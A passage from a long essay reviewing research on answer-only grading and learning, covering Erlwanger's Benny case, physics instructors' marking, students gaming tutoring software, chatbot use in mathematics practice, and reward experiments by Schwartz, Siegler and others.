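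A year of observation let Schoenfeld record how the marking scheme, the timetable and the teacher's remarks fitted together, which a single test couldn't have shown. But all twelve classes had similar homework and tests, so he couldn't show what the same pupils would have believed under a different examination. He also blamed textbooks as well as examinations. The teacher had told pupils that understanding mattered and that they shouldn't memorise blindly, but they seem to have paid more attention to what earned marks. The hours of drill may have influenced them just as much.

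### How instructors mark a bare answer

In *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) investigated how often graders give full credit for a right answer with little or no reasoning. They interviewed 30 physics instructors from universities and colleges in Minnesota. Each instructor marked five solutions to an examination problem from 0 to 10, as if their own students had written them.

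One student explained the reasoning in detail and reached the correct number after making two mistakes that cancelled out. Another also reached the correct number but wrote only a few equations, with no explanation. Every one of these equations also appeared in the detailed solution, with trivial changes at most, so the second student might have made the same mistakes without writing them down.

Thirteen instructors gave the bare solution the higher mark, twelve preferred the explained one, and five marked them equally. Yet almost all the instructors said they told students to show their reasoning. The researchers then analysed the interviews with the six instructors from the research university, who gave these marks:

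| Instructor | Explained, with two mistakes | Bare | Explaining pays if the chance of such mistakes is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | Anything |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 | Never pays |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | Below 25% |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | Anything |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | Never pays |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | Below 100% |

The last column isn't from the study. It assumes that a fully correct explanation would earn 10, and considers a student who has the right number and is deciding whether to explain it. If e is the chance that the explanation contains mistakes like those in the detailed solution, L is the marks they would cost, and b is the marks lost by leaving the explanation out, then explaining pays when

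e × L < b

Instructor 3 took off 3.2 marks for the mistakes and 0.8 for the missing explanation, so a student who is less than 75% sure of the reasoning loses fewer marks on average by leaving it out. This instructor required students to show their reasoning, but the penalty was too small to persuade the least confident students to do so. The calculation leaves out wrong answers, for which a student who shows some working may earn partial credit.

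Most of the six instructors wanted to see reasoning but were reluctant to take off marks without a definite mistake. Instructor 5 gave the bare solution full marks because it had the right answer and "doesn't say anything wrong". Instructor 2 assumed the student had thought exactly what he would have. Henderson and colleagues describe this in terms of who bears the burden of proof. Five of the six placed that burden on themselves, and took off substantial marks only if they could show that the student had misunderstood. Only instructor 1 expected the student to demonstrate understanding.

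Most of the six took marks off for mistakes in the working even though the final number was right, so this isn't quite answer-only grading. It can be worse for a student with the right number, because explaining the answer can lose marks, which couldn't happen if only the number counted.

The study may exaggerate the penalty for mistakes because the researchers had marked them with boxes. An instructor grading a pile of scripts might miss two mistakes that led to the right answer, and Instructor 2 spoke of taking off marks "if I spotted those mistakes". The two solutions also differed in explanation and visible mistakes, so a higher mark for the bare one doesn't necessarily mean that an instructor undervalued explanation. The researchers could have separated these effects by adding a correct solution with a full explanation.

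Thirty interviews are enough to show that experienced instructors disagree widely about the same piece of work, and the instructors' comments give plausible reasons. The interviews give only a rough idea of how common each approach is. Because 13 of the 30 instructors preferred the bare solution, the true share among similar instructors could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths. Students' actual marks may differ again, because teaching assistants often do the grading, as Marshman, Maries and colleagues (2016) note.

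The study also did not follow any students to see whether they stopped explaining. Henderson and colleagues say earlier research showed that grading affects students more than instructors' advice does, but one of the works they cite for this is Schoenfeld's article, which had no comparison group.

Petcovic and colleagues similarly reported in 2013 that instructors may credit a student with understanding because the final number is right, even when the written procedure contains mistakes. Graders disagree in mathematics as well as physics. When 202 educators and scientists marked invented answers to very easy mathematics problems, the same answer could earn anything from no marks to full marks, depending on the grader. None of these studies shows how many school teachers check only the final number.

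Some graders have rules against giving credit for a right answer reached through invalid reasoning. Under the University of Minnesota's *Grading*, a guide for physics graders, students who get stuck on the algebra and invent a step to reach an answer earn no points for logical execution. Their total score is no higher than that of a student who took the same approach to the physics but admitted to not knowing how to finish.

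## Benny's rules and guessing in software that checks answers

The Minnesota physics instructors disagreed about how to grade an answer with no work shown, but they all read what the students had written. In the early 1970s, a twelve-year-old named Benny was learning mathematics in a class where an aide only compared his answers with a key. He moved on to new work when 80% of them matched.

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes what a sixth-grade boy, whom Erlwanger called Benny, had learned. Erlwanger was a doctoral student at the University of Illinois who had come to the class to help pupils in difficulty. Benny didn't seem to need help, since his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils and he was in a small group that had completed more units than anyone else in the class. Since second grade he had used Individually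 Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which pupils worked alone through printed exercises and took a test when they felt ready.

### Benny's rules

Benny wrote 2/10 as 1.2. He added the 2 and the 10 to get 12, then decided where to put the decimal point. The same method turned both 4/11 and 11/4 into 1.5, and when Erlwanger asked whether it mattered which number was on top, Benny said it wouldn't change the answer. When converting decimals to fractions, he thought 0.5 could be 3/2, 2/3, 1/4 or 4/1, because the two numbers in each fraction add up to 5.

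| Exercise | Benny's method | Benny's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/10 as a decimal | Add top and bottom, then place the point | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 + 0.4 | Add the digits, then count decimal places | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 2 + 0.8 | Add the digits, then count decimal places | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 8 × 0.4 | Multiply the digits, then count decimal places | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3/10 + 4/10 | Add the tops and keep the bottom | 7/10 | 7/10 |
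| 2/1 + 1/2 | Add the tops and add the bottoms | 3/3, or 1 | 2½ |

Benny used each of these rules consistently, could explain it, and kept to it when questioned, so he wasn't guessing. He told Erlwanger that fractions had "100 different kinds of rules". He thought a very clever man had invented them all, and that it must have taken about 50 years.

Some of Benny's rules were right. To multiply decimals, he multiplied the digits and gave the answer as many decimal places as the numbers in the question had in total, which works. But he placed the decimal point the same way when he added, so he got 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4. A teacher who saw only his multiplication would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

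### How he passed the tests

Erlwanger found that Benny could add fractions and multiply decimals correctly in most of the exercises. Many exercises asked pupils to fill in a blank after a model answer, such as 6 24/100 = 6.24. Pupils could easily copy the pattern by moving the 24 across, without knowing what a hundredth is. Erlwanger watched Benny trace over the dotted numerals of one model answer and then race through the rest of the set. Benny's questions suggested he was looking for a pattern.

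When he scored below 80%, Benny looked for a pattern in the correct answers and quickly changed his own to fit. But he didn't conclude that his rules were wrong. He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal, and that the aide would mark 2/4 wrong if the key had 1/2. From this he wrongly concluded that his other rejected answers were also right, but in a form the key didn't list. For example, he thought that 2 + 0.8 was 1.0 and that 2 + 8/10 was 2 8/10. He expected to lose both marks if he swapped the two answers, "but really they're the same, no matter what the key says."

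This explains why years of marking hadn't removed the bad rules. In the update rule from the first section, a cross lowers a pupil's estimate of the method that produced it, but Benny had good reason to ignore crosses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pupil is 95% sure of each answer and the answer key counts a third of right answers as wrong because of their form. After a cross, the chance that the answer was really wrong rises from 5% to only about 14%, because most crosses are on right answers. If the aide accepted every equivalent form, a cross would always mean a mistake.

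Part of the fault lay with a poor answer key. If the aide had accepted 2/4, Benny would have had less reason to believe that 0.07 was as good as 0.7, even though the aide would still have been grading only answers.

When Erlwanger, the interviewer, remarked that finding answers seemed to be like a game, Benny agreed with some emotion and said, "It's like a wild goose chase." He complained that the aide and the teacher "just go by the key" rather than by whether an answer is true.

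Benny's case comes closest to a pure outcome reward of any classroom case in this literature. The geometry examiners in New York gave marks for written steps, and most of the researchers who set absurd word problems gave no marks at all. In Benny's class, the aide had to check answers as quickly as possible, and the marked work went straight back to him. His teacher would hear about a problem only if he raised it. Erlwanger concluded that the testing programme "rewards correct answers only regardless of how they were obtained", and that this allowed undesirable ideas to develop.

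The pass mark weakened the signal further. Pupils moved on once they got 80% right, so a rule that failed on a fifth of the questions could go uncorrected. Pupils who fell short did more exercises on what they had missed and then took the test again. On a 20-question test, a pupil with a 70% chance of getting each question right has about a 24% chance of reaching the required 16 in one attempt, but a 56% chance of reaching it at least once in three, even without learning anything in between.

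### Trying to change the rules

Erlwanger visited the school twice a week for eight weeks, for 45 minutes each time. After some exploratory interviews he began to teach Benny about decimals and fractions, stressing what they meant. Benny was eager to learn and eventually seemed to know what he was doing.

Five weeks later, Erlwanger interviewed Benny again. Benny now correctly wrote 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as 0.08. He no longer turned 4/11 into 1.5, but said that nobody could write it as a decimal because "you can only work with 10." He still thought that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07, but said that 3/10 + 4/10 was 0.7. He explained the difference by saying that the second question had no decimals in it. He also still thought that 2/1 + 1/2 was one whole.

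The visits totaled at most twelve hours, which is little compared with more than four years of IPI. Benny was also presumably still doing IPI exercises between visits, so his surviving rules may have kept producing answers that were marked correct. The interview therefore can't show whether he kept those rules out of habit or because they still worked on the exercises.

Measuring things seems to have unsettled Benny more than instruction did. He found that he was 157.5 cm tall and a friend was 145.5 cm, and he knew that together they came to 303.0 cm, but his rule for written sums gave 30.30. He had found similar conflicts in other measurements and seemed determined to explain them. An answer key could show only that 30.30 didn't match, which he was used to explaining away, but a combined height of 30 cm for two boys was much harder to dismiss.

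### One pupil and many readers

Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, traced how other researchers have used the Benny article. They found 311 references to it in 253 publications. The most common use (36%) was to support the claim that pupils form their own ideas about mathematics. Another 25% were to show that correct answers don't imply understanding, and 13% were to criticise programmes like IPI, which broke mathematics into small testable behaviours.

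Benny's case is enough to refute his teacher's assumption that any pupil who keeps scoring 80% must understand the work. Criticising the programme requires more evidence. Erlwanger had no comparison group, and nobody knows what rules Benny would have invented in an ordinary class. A child whose teacher explains everything at the board can also wrongly apply the rule for multiplying decimals to addition. Erlwanger also did not establish how many of the other fast pupils had rules like Benny's.

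IPI also changed several things at once. Benny didn't discuss his work with classmates, most of whom were on different units, and he spoke to his teacher mainly to get a test, a new assignment or some help. One conversation about 1.2 might have exposed the rule, even if the aide had kept checking answers in the same way. To the objection that the marking was to blame rather than the programme, Erlwanger answered that the two went together, because the programme gave the marking to an aide and left the teacher out of it. That is a fair description of IPI, but it means the case can't show how much damage the answer key alone would have done. Erlwanger blamed the programme's narrow objectives, its style of exercise and its reliance on solitary study.

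Leatham and Winiecke quote other researchers who defend drawing general lessons from Benny because the analysis explains how a case like his can happen. They add that some publications get the details wrong or claim more than Erlwanger did. In later versions of his work, Erlwanger stopped calling Benny's ideas misconceptions, because using the word meant judging them from an adult's point of view. He also completed five more case studies for his dissertation, but the journal that published Benny's printed only one of them.

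### Guessing and clicking through hints

*Procedural and Conceptual Understanding*, a Penn State World Campus course page, notes that Benny's programme resembles many of the self-guided computer programs that pupils use today. Computers also make shortcuts easier to count because they record every answer and request for help.

Researchers noticed the problem soon after computers were first used for teaching. Tait, Hartley and Anderson reported in 1973, the year of Erlwanger's article, that some pupils working at a teletype took the correct answer from the feedback and ignored the rest. A high-school student later called this kind of behavior "sleazing". In *Gaming the System*, a look back at the research, Baker recalls holding a contest to find a politer name. The winner was "gaming the system", which means trying to succeed by exploiting regularities in the software instead of thinking about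 the material.

Pupils game software that checks answers in two main ways. In systematic guessing, a pupil enters 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the program accepts one. In hint abuse, a pupil clicks through the hints without reading them until the last one gives the answer.

Pupils lose little by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty. Trying the options on a four-item menu one by one takes 2.5 attempts on average, which may take less time than reading the question. Many tutoring programs try to prevent this by counting a skill as learned only when pupils get it right at the first attempt, where a guess on the same menu succeeds a quarter of the time. But *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) describes how patient pupils can still finish a lesson without learning it, because the program eventually runs out of new problems and repeats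 old ones, and teachers sometimes move slow pupils on so that they don't fall too far behind.

Their study measured the behaviour in 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14, in five classes, who spent two lessons learning to draw scatterplots with a tutoring program. Two observers watched the pupils one at a time, in a fixed order, for 20 seconds each, looking from the corner of an eye so that pupils wouldn't notice. They observed each pupil about eight times.

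Gaming took up 3% of pupils' time, compared with 11% for chatting about other things. The observers saw 24% of pupils game at least once. The true share was probably higher, because a pupil who games a tenth of the time has about a 43% chance of not gaming in any of eight observations. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, which Baker and other colleagues published in 2008, reports that 10% to 40% of students gamed across the systems studied.

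### Whether gaming reduces learning

In the scatterplot study, pupils who gamed more did worse on the test afterwards (a correlation of −0.38). No other kind of time-wasting was reliably linked to test scores. The eight pupils who gamed most averaged 44% on the test, while the 53 who were never seen gaming averaged 78%.

But those eight had started far behind, averaging 8% on the test before the lesson, compared with 49% for the others. They may have gamed because they didn't understand the material. Baker and colleagues therefore compared them with the 24 pupils who had never gamed and had started equally low. These pupils averaged 68% at the end, well above the heavy gamers' 44%. With only eight heavy gamers, a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.10).

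Even stronger evidence that heavy gamers learned less wouldn't prove that gaming was the cause. Pupils who care only about finishing, or who have given up on mathematics, might game more and also learn less for reasons other than gaming. Boredom is a less likely explanation, because the heavy gamers spent about as much time as the others chatting, staring into space and being distracted in similar ways. They also talked more with the teacher and classmates about the work, perhaps to get answers from them.

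Observing pupils discreetly is slow, so researchers trained programs to find gaming in the software's records. *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2005) describes a detector meant to work on new lessons and new groups of pupils. Other detectors use rules written by experts, such as one that flags a string of quick answers after errors.

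The link between gaming the system and poor learning depends on the setting. In *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations*, Huang, Dang and colleagues (2023) applied an established detector with 13 such rules to students using an algebra tutor. Flagged gaming had no association with learning across the whole group, and for a large share of the students, more of it went with more learning. Some students skip to the last hint to study it as a worked example, and their records look the same as those of students who copy the answer and move on.

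Huang and colleagues then compared each student's gaming with that of other students at the same point in the lesson, and counted only the excess as a tendency to game. This measure was more closely associated with poor learning, as would be expected if bad design drives many students to guess. In a year of data from an algebra tutor, features of the lessons explained 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times what any earlier study had explained by differences between students. Students gamed more where the material was abstract or unclear. But in a 2011 study of another tutor, differences between students explained 50% of the variation and differences between problems explained 19%. Both findings may be right, because whole lessons can differ in design far more than the problems within one program.

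The best evidence that gaming causes harm comes from attempts to stop it. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which interventions aimed at gaming reduced it and improved learning, although such interventions may also help pupils in other ways. In Baker's experience, pupils in real classrooms who are told to stop usually start again as soon as the teacher walks away.

Gaming can also involve thought. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), ten university students thought aloud while using a chemistry tutor. The researchers found gaming in a third of the short stretches of work they examined. During these, students often said more than at other times and were more likely to notice errors, but they planned less. They were reacting to the program's last response, much as Benny reacted to his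 marked work. Ten university students talking to a researcher may not behave like a class of twelve-year-olds, but the finding fits Benny, who put real effort into matching the answer key.

A program that counts guessed answers as signs of knowledge produces records as misleading as Benny's test scores. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) warns that data containing a lot of gaming can make teaching look more effective than it was.

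### Practising with a chatbot

Since late 2022, students have been able to paste a word problem into ChatGPT or a similar chatbot and copy the answer, which is easier than clicking through hints. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics program with more than four million users a year. They compared word problems, which students can paste, with graph problems, which require them to read and move parts of a plot on the screen.

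In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% in college courses, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. It hardly changed in fifth grade. On college placement tests, the same relative drop appeared only when students worked unsupervised.

Supervised students also did worse. On questions that the program had assigned at random, their odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower an 80% chance to 75%. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* notes that the researchers couldn't see whether anyone was using a chatbot. It is hard to think of another cause that would affect only the problems students can paste into a chatbot, and help them only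 on unsupervised tests. But the researchers can't tell from the records whether the students who copied were the ones who later failed.

An experiment is better for that kind of claim. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes one with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

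The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4, which would give them the answer if they asked. A third group had a version instructed to give hints but not full solutions. Its instructions also included the correct solution and teachers' advice about common mistakes. An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the results on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures here for each chatbot group are the average for students without a chatbot plus the estimated effect of having that chatbot.

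| Help during practice | Practice score | Examination score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot that gave answers | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The answer-giving chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered examination scores by 17%. The chatbot is very likely the cause, because the school had placed students in these classes at random and the researchers then randomised the classes. The size of the loss is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 30%. The hint-giving version more than doubled practice scores but made no measurable difference in the examination, so better practice scores did not mean that students had learned more in either group.

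Many students seem to have copied the chatbot's answers. The message they sent most often to the answer-giving chatbot was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent it the same question, it was right only 51% of the time. Students' practice scores dropped on the problems it tended to get wrong, by about as much whether its mistake was in arithmetic or reasoning. Students who were following the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic mistakes. The students with this chatbot didn't think they had learned any less than the others. Like Benny, they couldn't easily tell, because their practice answers were getting better marks.

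The experiment shows what happens when students can get answers without working them out. It is weaker evidence about grading, because the marking scheme may have given credit for more than the final answer. Teachers wrote the scheme, and independent graders used it to mark the practice and the examination, which both counted towards students' final grades.

The results do show how such a system can make copying pay. If practice and examination had equal weight, access to the answer-giving chatbot would have gained a student 0.137 on one and lost 0.054 on the other, so the average student would have come out ahead while learning less. With w as the examination's share of the mark, the chatbot stops paying when

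0.137 × (1 − w) = 0.054 × w

which gives a w of about 72%. A school that gave practice more than 28% of the mark would have been rewarding students, on average, for using a tool that left them less able to solve the problems alone. But all three groups earned marks in the same way, so the experiment can't show whether fewer students would have asked for the answer if practice hadn't counted.

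## Experiments that controlled what was rewarded

Psychologists have compared different ways of earning rewards, mostly in simple games where they could record every move.

### A game with seventy right answers

The psychologist Barry Schwartz (1982), in *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*, had undergraduates play a game with two buttons and a five-by-five grid of lights. At the start, only the top left light is on. One button moves the light one step right and the other moves it one step down. The player wins by moving it to the bottom right corner, which takes four presses of each button in any order. A fifth press of either button loses the round.

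A winning sequence has eight presses, and choosing which four belong to the first button fixes the whole sequence. The number of ways to choose them is

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70

There are 256 possible sequences of eight presses, so someone pressing at random would win about 27% of the time.

Schwartz ran seven experiments with 115 undergraduates in all. Students who were paid for each success settled into repeating a sequence, although any of the seventy winning sequences would have earned as much. When the payments stopped, their sequences became more varied. When Schwartz paid for only some of the winning sequences, students settled on routines that met the narrower requirement.

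Repeating a practised winning sequence is sensible for someone who just wants the money, because all winning sequences pay the same and a practised one takes less thought and makes mistakes less likely. The routine becomes a problem only if it interferes later, when the player needs to know why it works.

When Schwartz told students at the start to find the rule that decided whether a sequence would be rewarded, they didn't fall into a routine. But having previously been rewarded for successful sequences made students worse at discovering rules.

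One possible reason is that students learn nothing new by repeating a winning sequence. Suppose a student is considering three rules, made up for this example, and writes L and R for the two buttons.

| Sequence tried | If the rule is four presses of each | If it must also start with LL | If all the Ls must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLLLRRRR | Wins | Wins | Wins |
| LLRRLRLR | Wins | Wins | Loses |
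| LRLRLRLR | Wins | Loses | Loses |

A student can't tell which rule is right from winning with the first sequence, even a hundred times, whereas a single win with the third sequence rules out two of the rules. A worksheet of only consistent word problems has the same weakness as the first sequence.

In the last of the seven experiments, Schwartz stopped rewarding successful sequences during the search for the rule, but the earlier rewards interfered just as much. If the same holds at school, leaving one test ungraded won't undo a habit that marks have built up. This could explain why the Berlin pupils calculated answers to absurd problems in an ungraded test, but so could several other things.

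Schwartz also tried rewarding variety, and students found routines that met the requirement with as little variation as possible. For example, if each sequence only has to differ from the one before, a student can keep alternating between two. Pupils who get marks for using more than one method might likewise just memorise two.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990), in *Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery*, did not find the harm that Schwartz had reported. They rewarded one group of college students for pressing two keys in a particular sequence. A second group got rewards unrelated to what they pressed, and a third group had no practice. All three groups then tried to discover the rules behind a series of problems. The groups solved the same number of problems and needed the same number of attempts.

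The two groups that practised also became equally repetitive. Steele and colleagues suggested that people may fall into a routine simply by repeating a task. If so, a pupil who does forty similar exercises could develop a routine whether or not anyone marks the work.

The second group is an imperfect comparison, however, because these students still received rewards. Some rewards must have come just after a sequence a student was repeating, so the student may have believed that the sequence had earned them. That could explain why the second group became as repetitive as the first, but not why students with a history of earned rewards did as well on the rules as complete beginners.

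Schwartz (1988), in *The Experimental Synthesis of Behavior*, describes four experiments in which rewarding particular successful patterns again led to worse performance on later tasks that were quite unlike the practice. He acknowledges that the practice combined rewards with a procedure that makes people highly repetitive, so either might have caused the harm.

In the same year, Gross and Gutman reported that the harm depended little on how repetitive students had become, or on whether all or only some of their successes had been rewarded. Grabitz and Hammerl (1993), in *Transfer Effects as a Function of Sequential and Quantitative Schedule Constraints*, cite this result and call the cause of the harm "far from clear".

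Their own experiment instead found a benefit from earning rewards. They let 64 students at the University of Düsseldorf play video games for half an hour, then made some of them play one game to get access to another. Afterwards, all the students had to work out which button went with which pattern of lights. Those who had earned access to a game were right on about 79% of trials near the end of each problem, compared with about 70% for the others. The first group also tried a wider range of sequences in a second task. But playing one game to unlock another is very different from repeating a right answer, so this experiment is only weak evidence about Schwartz's original finding. It does show that earning rewards doesn't always make people worse at finding rules.

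There is stronger evidence for the routine than for the harm. Schwartz first saw the routine in animals. In *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons* (1980), twelve pigeons did the same kind of task, pecking two keys to move a light, and each bird came to rely mainly on one of the seventy winning sequences.

### Rewards as payment and as information

A learner enjoys a reward and also learns from it that something worked. Schwartz thought the enjoyment made his pigeons repeat themselves. In *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement* (1982), he fed pigeons only when a winning sequence differed from the one before. Alternating between two sequences would have earned every reward, but no bird got more than half of them.

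Page and Neuringer later suspected that the pigeons were failing because they had to peck each key exactly four times. When the researchers dropped this requirement, the pigeons earned significantly more rewards, according to *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*. The original failure is therefore poor evidence that rewards stop animals from varying what they do.

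People use rewards as information. Doolan and Bizo (2013), in *Reinforced Behavioral Variability in Humans*, had 39 Australian undergraduates type six-digit sequences of 1s and 2s and work out which was correct. The target was 211212, one of 64 possible sequences. One group earned points only for the target. Another group also earned a point about once a minute for a different sequence that they had seldom typed.

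By the end, students who earned points only for the target sequence were typing it more often than those who also earned points for variety. Rewarding variety had helped rats learn difficult sequences in an earlier experiment, but these students had been told that a point meant a correct sequence, so the extra points probably misled them. Benny's answer key had the opposite fault and marked some correct answers wrong. The strictest answer-only credit worked best in this experiment, but the students only had to find one sequence, with no underlying reason to understand.

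*Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?* (Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger payments help people find a rule. The experiment used eight cards, divided into two groups of four. Each card showed a square or a triangle, which was large or small and black or white. Participants guessed each card's group and then learned whether they were right. Some groupings followed a simple rule, such as large versus small. Others depended on two or three features, and the hardest had no simple rule.

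In the first experiment, 418 adults saw each card twice and then took a test on the same eight cards. A perfect score gave some of them a 6.25% chance of a $10 bonus and guaranteed it for others. The two groups did about equally well. The researchers lengthened the practice and changed how the bonus worked in four more experiments, but larger payments still showed no clear benefit. When another 200 people had the rule in front of them and only had to apply it, higher stakes made them take more time and do slightly better.

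The card experiments also suggest that people don't always take a shortcut when only answers earn credit. Someone who memorised the eight cards without looking for a rule would have scored just as well on the test. But if everyone had done this, all the groupings would have been equally hard, since each meant memorising eight cards. People did best when one feature separated the groups and worst when there was no simple rule, so many of them must have been looking for a rule even though they didn't need one.

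Payment may do more harm when people already have a method and have to give it up. The psychologist Abraham Luchins studied this in the 1940s with puzzles about water jars. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the solver has to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

The solver first does several puzzles that can be solved by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. The solver then gets jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and has to measure out 25. The practised method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, which is wrong. The solver only needs to fill the 28-unit jar and pour off 3, but people who have just used the long method often fail to see this.

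McGraw and McCullers (1979), in *Evidence of a Detrimental Effect of Extrinsic Incentives on Breaking a Mental Set*, gave college students measuring puzzles and offered some of them money for solutions. The students offered money had more trouble dropping a long method when it stopped working. Both groups could tell whether they had measured the right amount, so they differed only in the offer of money.

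This fits the card experiments if payment makes people stick more firmly to the method they already use, since participants had no old method to abandon when they first saw the cards. That effect would also hurt a pupil who has used keywords for years and then meets an inconsistent problem in an important exam. But a jar puzzle solved in a single sitting is weak evidence for predicting what happens in exams.

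### When children hear only "right" or "wrong"

Siegler (1995), in *How Does Change Occur*, studied a shortcut that young children use without being taught. When an adult lays out two equal rows of objects and then spreads one row out, many five-year-olds say the longer row now has more. They are judging by length, which often works in everyday life and also works here if the adult adds an object while stretching the row. It fails when the adult only moves the objects apart. Understanding that moving objects doesn't change how many there are is called number conservation.

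Siegler worked with five-year-olds who didn't yet understand this. He used the method Siegler and Crowley describe in *The Microgenetic Method*, observing individual children frequently throughout a period of change and analyzing every trial closely, so he could see how their reasoning changed as well as how many answers they got right.

In Siegler's experiment, all the children heard whether their answers were right, and one group received only this feedback. Siegler also asked a second group to explain their own answers. He gave each child in a third group the correct answer and asked, "How do you think I knew that?"

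The third group learned the most. Children who explained their own answers learned little or no more than those who were only told whether they were right, so the third group probably didn't do better just because they talked more. Explaining why the longer row has more is practising a mistake, but a child who has to explain why the rows are equal must find a reason other than length, and may notice that the adult moved the objects.

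The children who heard only "right" or "wrong" could learn that judging by length had failed, but not what to do instead. The update rule for V is limited in the same way, since it can register that an approach failed but doesn't specify a better one.

Siegler's experiment didn't compare ways of grading, though it is sometimes taken as evidence against grading answers. The third group got the same feedback on their answers as everyone else and no credit for good explanations, but they still learned more. So answer-only feedback didn't keep children using the shortcut when an adult also had them think about why the right answer was right. Benny studied correct answers too, but he looked for a pattern that would reproduce them, and no adult asked him how anyone could have known them.

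Children who reasoned in several ways before the training also tended to learn more. They had alternatives when judging by length gave wrong answers. This matches one part of Schwartz's argument, that people who try only one thing find it harder to discover what works.

Feedback on answers can be enough when the problems expose the mistake clearly. Opfer and Siegler (2007), in *Representational Change and Children's Numerical Estimation*, gave second-graders a line with 0 at one end and 1,000 at the other and had them mark where various numbers belonged. Children of this age often place the smaller numbers much too far to the right, as if the line followed a logarithmic scale. On a strict scale of this kind, running from 1 to 1,000, the position of a number x would be

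1,000 × log(x) / log(1,000)

This puts 150 at about 725, which is 575 too far along. It puts 5 at about 233 and 725 at about 953, both only 228 too far. The mistake is largest for numbers near 145.

Researchers showed children the correct position of a number on a number line, without explaining why it went there. Correcting their estimates around 150 changed their thinking more than correcting those around 5 or 725. The change often came after a single correction, and children then placed numbers better over a wide range of the line, so they had not just memorised where 150 goes.

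Seeing the right position gives a child more information than hearing "wrong", but it is still feedback on an answer, with no credit for reasoning. Even so, it led to a better general idea of the number line. Much of the improvement depended on the choice of problems, as in Siegler's counting experiment with sums such as 24 + 3. An inconsistent problem with an obviously silly keyword answer might similarly help a pupil who relies on keywords.

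### Studying for the questions one expects

In the second part of *On Qualitative Differences in Learning* (1976), Ference Marton and Roger Säljö, education researchers in Gothenburg, describe an experiment in which they changed what students thought they had to do. University students read a long text in sections and answered questions after each one. One group answered questions about details in the text. The other group answered questions about the argument and also summarised each section in a few sentences. After the last section, both groups answered both kinds of question.

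The students who were asked about details came to read for details. This is consistent with students adapting to whatever earns credit, although here they were responding to questions rather than marks. A school test made up mainly of factual questions could have the same effect on pupils who are able to read for meaning.

The other group adapted less consistently, and only about half of them read for the meaning of the argument, as the researchers had intended. The rest realized they would have to produce a summary, so they noted which topics the text covered in order to mention them. They met the requirement without doing the thinking it was meant to prompt.

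Pupils in the New York geometry class did something similar when they memorised proofs for their exam. The Gothenburg results suggest that it is easier to push students towards shallow reading than to draw them away from it. However, the students had already spent many years in school and may have brought their habits to the experiment.

### From the laboratory to school

Most of these learners were adults who did an unfamiliar task for about an hour, whereas Benny had spent more than four years with his answer key. A longer history of rewards might produce a much stronger habit than Schwartz could create in a laboratory. It might also produce a weaker one, because pupils do many kinds of work for many teachers, while Schwartz's students played a single game. None of the experiments lasted long enough to settle this.

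The purpose of the task was also clearer in Schwartz's laboratory. Telling students to look for the rule was enough to keep them from falling into a routine, even though successes still counted. The geometry teacher Schoenfeld described gave similar advice with much less effect, but his pupils' grades depended on work they could complete without understanding, which gave them a reason to doubt him that Schwartz's students did not have.

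School marks also differ from the rewards in these experiments. A tick is mostly feedback, whereas a final grade can affect which courses or universities pupils get into, so it works more like a payment. Praise may differ from both. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments and found that people promised money or prizes for a task tended to spend less time on it afterwards when they were free to choose. Praise tended to increase the time college students spent, but not the time children spent. These experiments measured interest rather than understanding, so they bear on shortcuts only indirectly. Pupils who have lost interest in mathematics may have less patience for picturing a story, though pupils can also enjoy using shortcuts.

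The biggest gap in these experiments is that none of them gave one group credit for right answers and another group credit for sound reasoning on the same problems. Schwartz varied which sequences earned a reward, Osborn Popp and colleagues varied the size of the reward for a right answer, and Siegler varied what children did after hearing the result.

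## Warnings, realistic tasks and a redesigned course

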